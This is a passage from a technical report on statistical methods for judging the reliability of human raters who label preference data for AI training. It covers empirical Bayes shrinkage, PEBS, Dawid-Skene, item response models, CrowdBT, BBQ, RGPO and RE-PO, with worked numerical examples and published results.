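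Assignment bias also distorts the weight. If it varies between raters with a standard deviation of 3 points and is unrelated to their accuracy, it adds 9 to the estimate of τ², raising it from 16 to 25. With 50 items, the developer then puts a weight of 0.40 on each rater's own score instead of 0.30, so unequal queues lead the developer to trust the scores more. Shrinkage therefore can't replace good controls or a randomly assigned block.

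### PEBS

PEBS, the method that Raj proposed for correcting reward models for individual raters, applies the same weight to how people use a rating scale. A reward model gives each reply a number r, and rater j's own score s for that reply is modeled as

$$s = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

The offset β_j shows how generous the rater is in general. The slope α_j shows how many points the rater adds when the reward model's score rises by one. Raj fitted this line separately for each rater, estimated how much the true slopes and offsets vary across raters, and shrank each rater's two numbers toward the pool averages. Raj left the reward model unchanged.

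The main test used 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six scored replies each, and a reward model trained on the pooled PRISM preferences. Raj repeatedly held back a fifth of each person's ratings and predicted them from the rest.

| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| One line shared by all raters | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater, unshrunk | 23.73 | −7.02% |
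| A separate line for each rater, shrunk (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people their own lines, and shrinkage added 0.4 points. The weight formula would predict a small gain from shrinkage when people have nearly 50 ratings each. Raj estimates that offsets have a variance of about 116 and single ratings a noise variance of about 552, so someone with 48 ratings gets a weight of about 0.91 on their own offset. With six ratings, the weight would be about 0.56. Even the best method misses by 23 points on a typical reply, so knowing how someone uses the scale doesn't explain much about any particular score.

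Nearly all of the improvement came from shrinking the offsets, which cut the error by 7.46% on its own. Shrinking only the slopes cut it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the replies.

The improvement remained on harder tests but was smaller. It was 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when Raj held back whole conversations. The second figure better indicates how PEBS would do on a new topic. A rival method that sorts people into learned types reached 8.13% on that test but needed extra computation for each prediction. On harm ratings from PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%.

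PEBS did worse than the shared line at around three ratings per person and better from five, while unshrunk lines needed 20 to match it. If the variances were known exactly, shrinkage would never do worse than the shared line on average, however little data there was. PEBS probably does worse at three ratings because the estimates of slope and noise are unreliable with so little data. Raj advises using the shared line until a rater has five ratings.

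Even in the full data, 392 of the 1,394 raters (28.1%) had larger errors under PEBS than under the shared line. Some of these cases are due to chance, because the two lines are nearly the same for a typical rater and either could fit the held-back ratings better. But Raj also notes that shrinkage can be wrong for people who really are unusual, and recommends checking how well it works for raters from underrepresented groups, who may also have fewer ratings.

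PEBS can't improve a reward model's ability to pick the reply that a person prefers. If the slope is positive, stretching or shifting all the scores leaves their order unchanged, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without PEBS. However, PEBS can change the size of the gaps between scores, which matters for training. It lowered the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs by 5.7% on average, though the loss on a typical pair barely changed.

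PEBS gave an improvement of only 0.47% on MultiPref, a dataset in which people express preferences between responses on a five-point scale. Raj's formula for forecasting the benefit from a small pilot had predicted 17.96%, though it came within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets with more finely graded scores. Raj blames the assumption that scores vary around each rater's line in a bell curve, which doesn't hold for five ordered categories. This is a serious limitation, because developers mostly collect choices between responses. Results also depended on the underlying language model. In a side test that treated five qualities of a response, such as coherence, as raters, the error for coherence nearly tripled with one model.

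PEBS measures how people use a scale, so its slopes are not quality scores. The reward model learned from everyone's preferences together, so a low slope means a person's scores don't follow the common taste very closely. A careless rater would have a low slope, but so would a careful one who wants something else from a chatbot. Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM slopes to differences in raters' values, and much less of it to noise in their ratings. One person's slope was slightly negative even after shrinkage, which means they tended to prefer what the reward model scored lower. A developer who dismissed raters with low slopes would mostly be removing people with unusual values.

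### When raters with few items are different

The weight formula assumes that a score's precision is unrelated to the rater's true quality, which can easily be false. If careful people work slowly, raters with few items will be better than average. If the developer dismisses poor raters in their first month, raters with few items will be worse than average, because they include poor newcomers whom the developer hasn't yet dismissed.

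Suppose half the raters in a pool are slow, with 50 gold items each and an average true accuracy of 79%, and the other half are fast, with 500 gold items each and an average true accuracy of 71%. Within each half, true accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| Rater | Observed | Shrunk toward the pool (75%) | Shrunk toward raters with as many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 50 items | 79% | 76.8% | 79.0% |
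| Fast, 500 items | 78% | 77.7% | 76.7% |

The raw scores rank these two raters correctly, but ordinary shrinkage reverses the order because it pulls the slow rater's score down sharply toward an average that doesn't describe slow raters.

Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found this problem in estimates of how well children from poor families do as adults, depending on where in the United States they grew up. One measure is the chance that a Black child from a fairly poor family reaches the top fifth of incomes. Neighborhoods with many such families give precise estimates but tend to offer worse chances, so the noisiest scores belong to places that are better on average. Standard shrinkage pulls those scores too low. For a few of the measures, choosing neighborhoods by their shrunk scores gave worse places than choosing by the raw scores. (On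 the measure that a housing program in Seattle actually used, shrinkage still helped.)

Chen's remedy, CLOSE, estimates the average and spread of true values separately for each level of noise, then uses these estimates to shrink each score. In simulations based on 15 measures of mobility, CLOSE achieved more than 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. The standard method achieved 70% on average and only 40% for some measures.

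Separate spreads matter for raters too. If a developer removes the worst raters early, newcomers will vary more in quality than veterans, and a single τ² for both groups will shrink newcomers' estimates too much.

A simple check is to regress raters' scores on the logarithm of their standard errors. It takes minutes, so it is always worth doing. When Hull and Kolesár did this for schools, they found no clear relationship among elementary schools, and allowing for one barely changed the results. Among middle schools, those with noisier estimates were clearly worse, and allowing for this lowered the estimated spread of true school effects from 0.143 to about 0.09 standard deviations of pupils' scores.

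The number of items is also an imperfect guide to noise. With the same number of gold items, a rater who is right 60% of the time on a hard queue has 2.7 times the noise variance of one who is right 90% of the time on an easy queue. Estimates of teacher quality have a similar problem. Stacy, Guarino and colleagues found in *Does the Precision and Stability of Value-Added Estimates of Teacher Performance Depend...* that the year-to-year stability of a teacher's estimate could depend heavily on pupils' earlier achievement, race and family circumstances.

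Estimates for different raters can also share noise. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2018) uses the example of American football, where teams mostly play others in their own conference. A season's results can rank two teams within a conference quite precisely but leave a comparison across conferences very uncertain. The same problem arises when only one bilingual person connects two pools of raters. Giving each rater a single V would hide this, so the developer needs to know the noise in each difference between raters, which depends on the overlap.

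### Shrinking toward a group's average

CLOSE shrinks each rater's estimate toward the average of raters whose scores are similarly noisy, rather than toward the average of the whole pool. A developer could also shrink estimates toward the average for each rater's vendor, specialty, language or country. This often makes predictions more accurate, but it also means judging raters partly by how others in their group perform.

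For example, two raters both score 70% on 50 gold items, but one belongs to a group that averages 78% and the other to a group that averages 72%. With a weight of 0.30 on their own scores, their estimates are 75.6% and 71.4%. The 4.2-point gap comes entirely from other people's work. With 500 items each, the gap falls to 1.1 points, so the fairest way to reduce reliance on group averages is to collect more data on each rater.

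Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on what the group is and what the score is for. Months of experience and type of task are clearly connected to the work, and comparing a new medical rater with other new medical raters is often fairer than comparing them with the whole pool. Grouping by nationality or religion is harder to justify, because raters can't change either by working better, and a group's lower average may come from gold answers that reflect other people's tastes. In that case, shrinking toward the group average would build the same error into every member's score, including newcomers' scores.

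The same thing happens if the group rated harder items, so group averages are suitable targets only if they come from comparable items.

A developer who only wants to correct for generous or harsh scoring has more freedom to use group membership, since nobody loses work over an offset, but it may not help even then. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English could predict people's slopes and offsets in PRISM. Only gender had a detectable relationship with offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. In Hull and Kolesár's study of schools, adding every available measure of popularity, pupil selection and precision reduced the squared error by only 4.5%. If the gain is that small, a developer loses little accuracy by ignoring group membership when deciding about pay or dismissal.

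### Using the scores to study raters

Developers will also want to use rater scores to answer other questions, such as whether training works, and shrunk scores are unsuitable for many of these. If trained raters are truly 3 points more accurate and each rater has 100 gold items, w is 0.46 and comparing shrunk scores will show a gap of only 1.4 points. Raw scores give the right gap on average, because the noise cancels out across many raters.

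The problem is different when the score is the explanatory variable. Suppose a developer wants to know how strongly a rater's accuracy predicts the value of their labels to the reward model. Noise in the raw scores makes the relationship look weaker than it is, by the same factor of 0.46. Economists have often used shrunk scores to correct this. Chen, Gu and Kwon (2026), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, show that the correction works only if the amount of noise is unrelated to the outcome once true quality is taken into account. That is unlikely here, because raters with few items have noisier scores and also contribute fewer labels. Chen and colleagues recommend an older formula that doesn't need the assumption:

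$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) - \text{average noise variance}}$$

X is the raw score and Y is the outcome. As in the forecast tests, they should come from different items. In a similar analysis, Hull and Kolesár found that the estimated effect of a good elementary school on later test scores fell from 0.66 to 0.47 when they left each pupil's own result out of the school's score.

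The forecast test with a randomly assigned block has a related weakness. If raters with few items are better or worse than average, the slope can differ from 1 even when the estimates are shrunk and the routing is fair.

### Ranking and dismissal

Ranking raters requires more data than estimating an average. Suppose all raters in a pool judge 100 gold items of the same difficulty, with an average accuracy of 75% and a true spread of 4 percentage points, and the developer dismisses the 5% with the lowest scores. The results below assume that true accuracy and noise both follow bell curves.

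| Gold items per rater | w | Share of those dismissed who are truly in the bottom 5% | True average accuracy of those dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 27% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 37% | 69.4% |
| 500 | 0.81 | 64% | 67.6% |

With 1,000 raters and 100 items each, the developer would dismiss 50 people, about 31 of whom would not be among the 50 worst. Replacing all 50 with typical raters would still improve the data, because they are on average 5.6 points less accurate than the pool. About 3% of those dismissed would be better than average.

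Shrinkage leaves the order of the raters unchanged when everyone has the same number of items, but it can change the order when the numbers differ. Suppose half the pool have 50 items and half have 500, and the two halves are equally good. If the developer dismisses the lowest 5% by raw score, 87% of those dismissed will come from the half with 50 items, because their scores vary more by chance. With shrunk scores, 87% will instead come from the half with 500 items, because shrinkage keeps the scores of raters with 50 items close to the average.

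Neither result treats the two halves alike. Hull and Kolesár make this point about schools and suggest that anyone who objects to unequal selection rates should account for that in the decision rule, which leads to different cutoffs for different levels of noise. For raters, the bias of shrunk scores against people with long records is easier to defend because the developer has better evidence about them, although it means that a bad new rater can stay longer than a bad experienced one.

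A fixed standard is usually better than a quota, which dismisses people even from an excellent pool. But the developer shouldn't just compare scores with the standard, because both raw and shrunk scores can misstate how many raters fall short. If the minimum is 68% and each rater has 100 items, about 4% of raters truly fall short, but nearly 12% have raw scores below the minimum and only 0.5% have shrunk scores below it.

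The more useful number is the probability that a rater's true accuracy is below the minimum. For the rater observed at 62%, it is 18% after 50 items and 98% after 500. If wrongly dismissing a rater is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping one, the developer should dismiss someone only when this probability is at least 90%. The developer would therefore keep this rater after 50 items and give them more gold items, but dismiss them after 500.

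Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, treat selecting the best or worst from a noisy list as many decisions made together, and connect it to multiple testing, where a common goal is to limit the share of alarms that are false. A developer could likewise require that no more than one in ten dismissals be a mistake, and dismiss fewer raters when the data are too weak to meet that limit. Gu and Koenker, who apply their methods to kidney dialysis centers, also doubt that a single ranking makes sense for things with several kinds of merit. A rater may be excellent at code but careless about tone, for example.

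Published league tables encourage comparisons that the data don't justify. If two raters score 78% and 72% on 100 items each, there is only about a 75% chance that the higher scorer is truly better. Hull and Kolesár describe a grading system that ranks one school above another only when the probability that it is better is high enough, and otherwise gives both the same grade. If the required probability were 80%, these two raters would get the same grade.

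Raters respond to how a developer scores them, which none of these calculations account for. With 50 gold items, a rater who works harder and raises their accuracy by 10 points will see their shrunk score rise by only 3, so pay based on that score gives newcomers little reason to try. A rater with no record starts at the pool's average, so a poor rater can also improve their score by opening a new account.

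## Dawid-Skene and other models that infer the true label

The accuracy scores in the shrinkage examples came from gold items, which are expensive and mostly cover clear cases. A developer can also estimate accuracy without knowing the correct answers, as long as several raters label the same items. Raters who are usually right agree with each other more often than raters who guess, so the agreement rates between pairs of raters are evidence of each rater's accuracy.

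### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose raters 1, 2 and 3 all label the same responses "harmful" or "safe". Their chances of being right are a₁, a₂ and a₃, whichever label is correct. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, then

$$P(1 \text{ and } 2 \text{ agree}) = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

The algebra is simpler with e = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a rater who flips a coin and 1 for a rater who is always right. Replacing each a with (1 + e)/2 gives

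$$2\,P(1 \text{ and } 2 \text{ agree}) - 1 = e_1e_2$$

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%, then e₁e₂ is 0.48, e₁e₃ is 0.40 and e₂e₃ is 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only rater 1:

$$e_1^2 = \frac{(e_1e_2)(e_1e_3)}{e_2e_3} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30} = 0.64$$

So e₁ is 0.8, which makes e₂ 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and e₃ 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. The raters' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 75%.

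The square root could also be −0.8, and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same agreement rates. To rule this out, the developer has to assume that most raters do better than chance. The developer also needs at least three raters, because two raters provide only one equation for two unknowns.

The calculation also needs many shared items. With only 50, the figure of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.135. If it came out one standard error too low, at 0.165, the formula would give rater 1 an accuracy of 104%.

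### The Dawid-Skene steps

The calculation above assumes that each rater is equally accurate on harmful and safe responses. The Dawid-Skene model drops that assumption and handles any number of labels and raters. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, trace it to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene on inferring patients' true responses from recorded answers. Each rater has a confusion matrix, whose entry C_tk is the probability that the rater gives label k when the true label is t. Fitting the model usually starts from the majority vote on each item and then alternates between two steps.

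1. **Infer the labels.** For each item i, calculate the probability of each possible true label t from the current confusion matrices:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} \pi_{s} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}$$

2. **Update the confusion matrices.** For each rater j, add up these probabilities over the items where the rater gave label k, and divide by their total over all the rater's items:

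$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

Here y_ij is the label that rater j gave item i, and π_t is the share of items whose true label is t, which the developer also updates each round. The developer repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

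Suppose rater 1, who is right 90% of the time, calls a response harmful, while raters 2 and 3, who are right 80% and 75% of the time, call it safe. If half of all responses are harmful, "harmful" has a relative weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.045 and "safe" has a relative weight of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.06. The response therefore has a 43% chance of being harmful. In the next update, rater 1 gets 43% of the credit for a correct label and the other two get 57% each, whereas scoring against the majority vote would give rater 1 no credit.

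The confusion matrix can also separate some differences in threshold from differences in skill:

| Rater | Harmful responses labeled "harmful" | Safe responses labeled "safe" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs strong evidence to say "harmful" | 70% | 98% | 84% |
| Needs little evidence to say "harmful" | 90% | 78% | 84% |

These raters make opposite kinds of errors, and a developer who keeps only the average can't tell them apart. But if the instructions don't define where harm begins, the "true" labels reflect only the threshold that most raters used.

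### Shared mistakes and overlap

Dawid-Skene assumes that each item has one true label, an assumption that fails when more than one answer is legitimate. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known, which Ibrahim and colleagues call debatable. Raters who share a mistake can badly distort the results.

Suppose raters 2 and 3 both copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, while rater 1 works honestly and is right 90% of the time. The copiers always agree, so e₂e₃ is 1. Rater 1 agrees with each of them 74% of the time, so the other two products are 0.48. The same algebra gives rater 1 an accuracy of 74% and both copiers 100%. In effect, the model treats the chatbot's answers as the truth. This helps explain why Dawid-Skene sometimes ranked honest raters below simulated cheats in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A misconception about water and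 MDMA that most raters share would have the same effect.

The condition that raters do better than chance is easier to ensure. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, build it into their models by requiring each rater to say "yes" more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no. A rater who says "harmful" 40% of the time, whether or not the response is harmful, is exactly on the boundary of this constraint. The constraint prevents the fitting procedure from reversing all the labels, but it would misdescribe a rater who had swapped the two buttons by mistake.

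Raters don't need to label every item. Ibrahim and colleagues show that a developer can recover a rater's confusion matrix if the rater shares items with several others and, for each label, at least one of them rarely assigns it by mistake. Because the developer doesn't know which raters are good, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest assigning items so that every pair of raters has some in common. This is practical for a team of 20, which has 190 pairs, but much harder for 1,000 raters, who form 499,500 pairs.

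### Ambiguous items still lower the score

Huang and colleagues use Dawid-Skene in RGPO, the method for weighting preference labels. They argue that the reliability scores account for difficulty because the model estimates the scores together with the true preferences, so a rater who got many ambiguous comparisons "will not be unfairly penalized". This is false in general, as a simple example shows.

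Three raters are each right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones, and their errors are independent. If all three work on a queue of easy items, each pair agrees 90.5% of the time, so e² is 0.81 and each rater's estimated accuracy is 95%. If they work on a queue of hard items, each pair agrees 54.5% of the time, so e² is 0.09 and each rater's estimated accuracy is 65%. Inferring the labels doesn't remove this 30-point gap, and neither would more data, because both estimates correctly describe how often the raters were right.

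Mixed queues cause the same problem. A team of three with 90% easy items would score 93%, and an equally good team with 10% easy items would score 70%. Both scores are slightly above the true averages of 92% and 68%, because the raters' mistakes cluster on the hard items. As a result, the raters agree more often than they would if they had the same accuracy but made mistakes independently.

The claim is partly right, because a lone dissenter on a disputed item gets partial credit. On the hard queue, a rater outvoted two to one would get 35% credit and the other two would get 65% each. The three would average 55%, which is still far below what raters get for unanimous answers on easy items.

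Han and colleagues use models that allow items to differ in difficulty. Dawid-Skene is the special case in which every item is equally hard. They tested the models on labels from 5 dentists who examined about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay, and from nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers who judged whether one sentence implied another. In both datasets, Dawid-Skene predicted too many items with middling numbers of "yes" votes. Allowing for difficulty improved the fit on the X-rays and the predictions on both datasets, as long as the model kept separate accuracies for "yes" and "no" items. None of the models fit the Mechanical Turk ratings well.

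RGPO does have one helpful feature, which is that its measure of reliability doesn't depend on how many true ties a rater receives. Its possible true labels are "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", and a rater's reliability is the unweighted average of their accuracy on each. Suppose two raters both spot the better response 90% of the time when there is one, and recognize 60% of true ties. If ties make up 10% of the first rater's comparisons and 60% of the second's, their overall accuracies are 87% and 72%, but both have a reliability of (90 + 90 + 60)/3 = 80%.

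The tie category only helps with comparisons that really have no winner. If one response is clearly better but the other's confident tone makes it look right, the model still counts choosing the wrong one as an ordinary mistake. The average also penalizes raters who avoid ties. Someone who picks the better response 95% of the time when there is one, but never chooses "tie", has a reliability of only (95 + 95 + 0)/3 = 63%.

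### Adding difficulty to the model

GLAD, a model from 2009, gives each rater an ability and each item a level of ease. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, write it as

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_j e^{\gamma_i}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

θ_j is the rater's ability and e^γ is the item's ease. The three equal raters would all have an ability of 2.94. They are right 95% of the time on items with an ease of 1 and 65% of the time on items with an ease of 0.21. On extremely hard items, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%.

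Item response models, which come from educational testing, use a difference instead of a product. The most flexible of the three standard versions is

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ is right on item } i) = c_i + (1-c_i)\,\sigma\bigl(\alpha_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\bigr)$$

The difficulty β_i lowers every rater's chance of being right, the discrimination α_i controls how strongly ability matters, and c_i is the chance of being right by guessing. Setting c_i to 0 and α_i to 1 gives the simplest version, a relative of the Rasch model for raters' severity. In that version, accuracy can fall below 50% on very hard items, so the model can represent items that most raters get wrong. But the labels alone can't reliably identify such items. If 80% of raters wrongly call a response safe, the votes look the same as those for a safe response that 80% labeled correctly.

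Difficulty models still need overlap between queues. If one team sees only easy items and another sees only hard ones, doubling the ability of every rater on one team and halving the ease of that team's items leaves all of GLAD's predictions unchanged. As with item effects, the developer can't compare the two teams unless some raters or items connect their queues. Many programs will still produce estimates because they start with assumptions about the typical rater and item, but the estimates then depend on those assumptions.

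They also need several labels per item, because difficulty is hard to estimate from only a few votes. The three equal raters are unanimous on 86% of easy items and 32% of hard ones, so if half the items are hard, 27% of the unanimous items will be hard.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested how much this matters on six datasets with expert-confirmed answers. They fitted each model twice, once using the expert answers and once using only the crowd's labels, and compared the results. The two sets of rater ability estimates matched well on five datasets. Difficulty estimates were less dependable, and discrimination and guessing estimates were worse still.

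The exception was CIFAR10N, a set of small photos with three labels each. CIFAR10H, which has 51 labels per photo for photos from the same collection, had rater abilities that matched well. Raters in both sets labeled about 200 photos on average, and their accuracies varied by similar amounts. The number of labels per photo is therefore a likely reason for the difference, although two datasets aren't enough to be sure. Many developers buy only three labels per comparison.

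Models that include item difficulty were also slightly better at inferring the true labels, with the highest accuracy (F1) on four of the six datasets. The most stable version combined difficulty with a confusion matrix for each rater, which helped with animals that look alike. But all six tasks had a single correct answer, and Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates may be biased against people who hold valid minority views.

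### Models for comparisons

The models above treat "A is better" as a label like any other. CrowdBT, from 2013, instead extends the Bradley-Terry model, giving each thing compared a score s and each rater k a reliability η_k. As Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, set it out,

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ picks } a \text{ over } b) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_a - s_b) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_b - s_a)$$

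Rater k makes the choice predicted by the Bradley-Terry model with probability η_k, the rater's reliability, and the opposite choice otherwise. If response a's score is 2 higher than response b's, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks response a 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.9 picks it 80% of the time. If the scores are equal, every rater picks each response half the time.

CrowdBT therefore adjusts for one kind of difficulty without an extra term, because a rater's choice between two responses with nearly equal scores has almost no effect on the rater's estimated reliability. It doesn't adjust for a clearly worse response that sounds convincing. Bugakova and colleagues point out that it also can't distinguish a rater who always clicks the left-hand response from one who clicks at random, since both get a reliability near 0.5. Their model, factorBT, estimates how strongly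 each rater responds to irrelevant features such as position, so it can still use the rest of that rater's answers.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a Bayesian version called BBQ:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ picks } a \text{ over } b) = q_k\,\sigma(s_a - s_b) + \frac{1-q_k}{2}$$

BBQ uses the careful-or-coin-flip model that Liu and colleagues used for expert checks. It gives the same probabilities as CrowdBT if BBQ's quality q equals 2η − 1, where η is CrowdBT's reliability, so a reliability of 0.9 in CrowdBT is a quality of 0.8 in BBQ. The formulas differ only in that CrowdBT allows raters who are worse than chance. Two other differences matter more in practice. BBQ's starting assumptions pull its estimates for raters with little data toward typical quality, as shrinkage does, and its fitting procedure improves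 the fit at every step.

Aczel and colleagues collected comparisons of images from 28 compression models and repeatedly resampled the raters. BBQ identified the model at the top of an official leaderboard in 99% of samples, compared with 85% for CrowdBT and 75% for a Bayesian model that ignored rater quality. All three recovered the overall ranking about equally well. Aczel and colleagues attribute CrowdBT's problems to the fact that the crowdsourced raters each made fewer than 40 comparisons. BBQ did better than the model that ignored rater quality only when there were several raters with several comparisons each.

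The paper offers only weak evidence that the quality scores are accurate for individual raters. The scores correlated with how often raters agreed with the final ranking, but that ranking depended on the same raters' choices. The correlation was 0.55 for raters who had passed vision and display checks and 0.72 for those who hadn't. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation.

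CrowdBT and BBQ are best suited to ranking a fixed set of items, such as 28 models, that each appear in many comparisons. They can then compare two raters who never judged the same pair, because the raters' pairs have models in common. Training data usually lacks this overlap, since each response is new and appears in only one or a few comparisons. If only one rater judged a pair and neither response appears anywhere else, the scores can take whatever values explain that rater's choice.

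### RGPO and RE-PO

A language model can fill this gap by predicting which response people would prefer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the CrowdBT formula, but take the probability from the model they are training. If the model currently gives the chosen response a probability p of being truly preferred, and the rater's reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

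$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The rater's new reliability is the average w over their labels. For a rater with a reliability of 0.8, w is 0.97 when p is 0.9, and the label counts almost fully. When p is 0.1, w falls to 0.31, and training pushes the model mostly toward the response the rater rejected. When p is 0.5, w stays at 0.8, so a close comparison neither raises nor lowers the rater's reliability.

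RE-PO can therefore score raters who share no items, and it doesn't penalize them for comparisons where the model rates the two responses about equally. But the model's errors can distort the reliability estimates. If the model wrongly favors a confident tone, RE-PO gives lower reliability to raters who aren't swayed by it, and the model then learns less from their labels.

RGPO uses rater reliability in two ways. First, it uses Dawid-Skene to infer the preferred response for each comparison and drops those classified as ties. Then it weights the remaining comparisons by how strongly their reliable raters agree. With the settings from the main experiments, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88, and one where four equally reliable raters split 3 to 1 has a weight of 0.59.

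The table shows win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with a reference model's. All the models in the table were trained with DPO.

| Method | Preference data | Trained model | Standard DPO | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO | MultiPref, 227 raters | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | MultiPref, 227 raters | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
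| RGPO | HelpSteer2, raters unknown | Llama 3 8B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RGPO | HelpSteer2, raters unknown | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref, 227 raters | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RE-PO | MultiPref, 227 raters | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts, raters unknown | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| RE-PO | UltraFeedback prompts, raters unknown | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |

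Both methods usually helped with other training algorithms too. Across two benchmarks, RGPO raised 32 of 36 win rates. RE-PO improved on the standard versions of all four algorithms tested, though simply making the labels less certain sometimes worked better.

These gains are weak evidence that the scores are right for individual raters. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone whose label came first in the list as one rater, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. Cao and colleagues treated the UltraFeedback data as the work of a single imaginary rater. Yet in this table, each method's largest gain came on data without rater identities. The improvement may come mostly from giving doubtful labels less influence, regardless of who produced them.

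Dropping disputed comparisons probably matters a lot for RGPO, which classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the comparisons on which raters reported the least confidence, but this raised the Llama win rate to only 36.1%. RGPO must therefore do something more useful than that filter, but this test doesn't show that RGPO's scores identify the best raters.

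Neither paper checks real raters' scores against gold items or expert reviews. Huang and colleagues describe how the scores are distributed and note that the lowest ones on MultiPref mostly belong to raters with very few labels. A developer who dismissed the lowest-scoring raters would mainly be dismissing newcomers.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with known reliabilities by adding artificial noise to copies of a dataset and using GPT-4o's labels as the truth. RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the actual amount of noise. This is evidence that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold. Real raters are harder to score because their mistakes tend to cluster on certain kinds of items and follow their habits.

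RE-PO's reliability estimates for MultiPref raters also depended on the starting value. Cao and colleagues tried starting values between 0.80 and 0.99 for each rater, and most of the final scores were closer to 1 when the starting value was higher. Every run still had a tail of low scorers. RE-PO may therefore be able to find raters who need a second look, but a developer shouldn't use its scores to judge whether a rater meets a contract's 90% accuracy requirement.

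### When a simple average does better

Dawid-Skene can do worse than a plain average when there is little data. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) tested this using only language models as raters. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five models from a pool of ten, and every model on a panel scored every item. The table shows how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings.

| Items | Number of items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
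|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 50 | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Chatbot replies | 50 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Chatbot replies | 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

Dawid-Skene did worse than the average on all three tasks with 50 items, but better with the full datasets. On a five-point scale, each rater's confusion matrix has 25 entries, so 50 ratings provide only two per entry on average. Dawid-Skene also ignores the order of the scale, so it has to learn separately how often a rater gives a 5 to an item whose true label is 4 and how often they give such an item a 1.

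AGORA, Ahn's alternative, assumes that the ratings rise with an item's quality θ_i:

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ gives at least } k) = \sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i - \beta_{jk})$$

AGORA gives each rater one reliability α_j and a set of thresholds β_jk. For a five-point scale, that is five parameters per rater, compared with 20 free parameters for Dawid-Skene (each row of its 5×5 matrix has to add up to 1). A strict rater and a lenient one can also have the same reliability but different thresholds, which matters for oversight data. If raters share a bias, though, AGORA would include it in its estimate of the true label, as Ahn acknowledges.

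This advantage depends on the rating scale. Ahn proves that with only two labels, such as "harmful" and "safe", Dawid-Skene needs no more items than the ordered model to reach a given accuracy, provided both models are correct. The results also describe how well each method scores the items, and a method could do that well while misjudging some of the raters, particularly when the panel is large enough for individual errors to cancel out.

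### Comparison with value-added regression

Both approaches estimate something about individual raters from many labels, but they need different data.

| | Value-added regression | Dawid-Skene | GLAD and item response models | CrowdBT and BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Gold answers, expert checks or another outside measure | Inferred labels | Inferred labels | Inferred scores |
| Overlap | None with good controls, several raters per item with item effects | Several raters per item | Several raters per item, preferably more than three | Responses or models that appear in many comparisons |
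| Difficulty | Recorded traits or item effects | The same for all items with the same true label | A separate value for each item | How close the two scores are |
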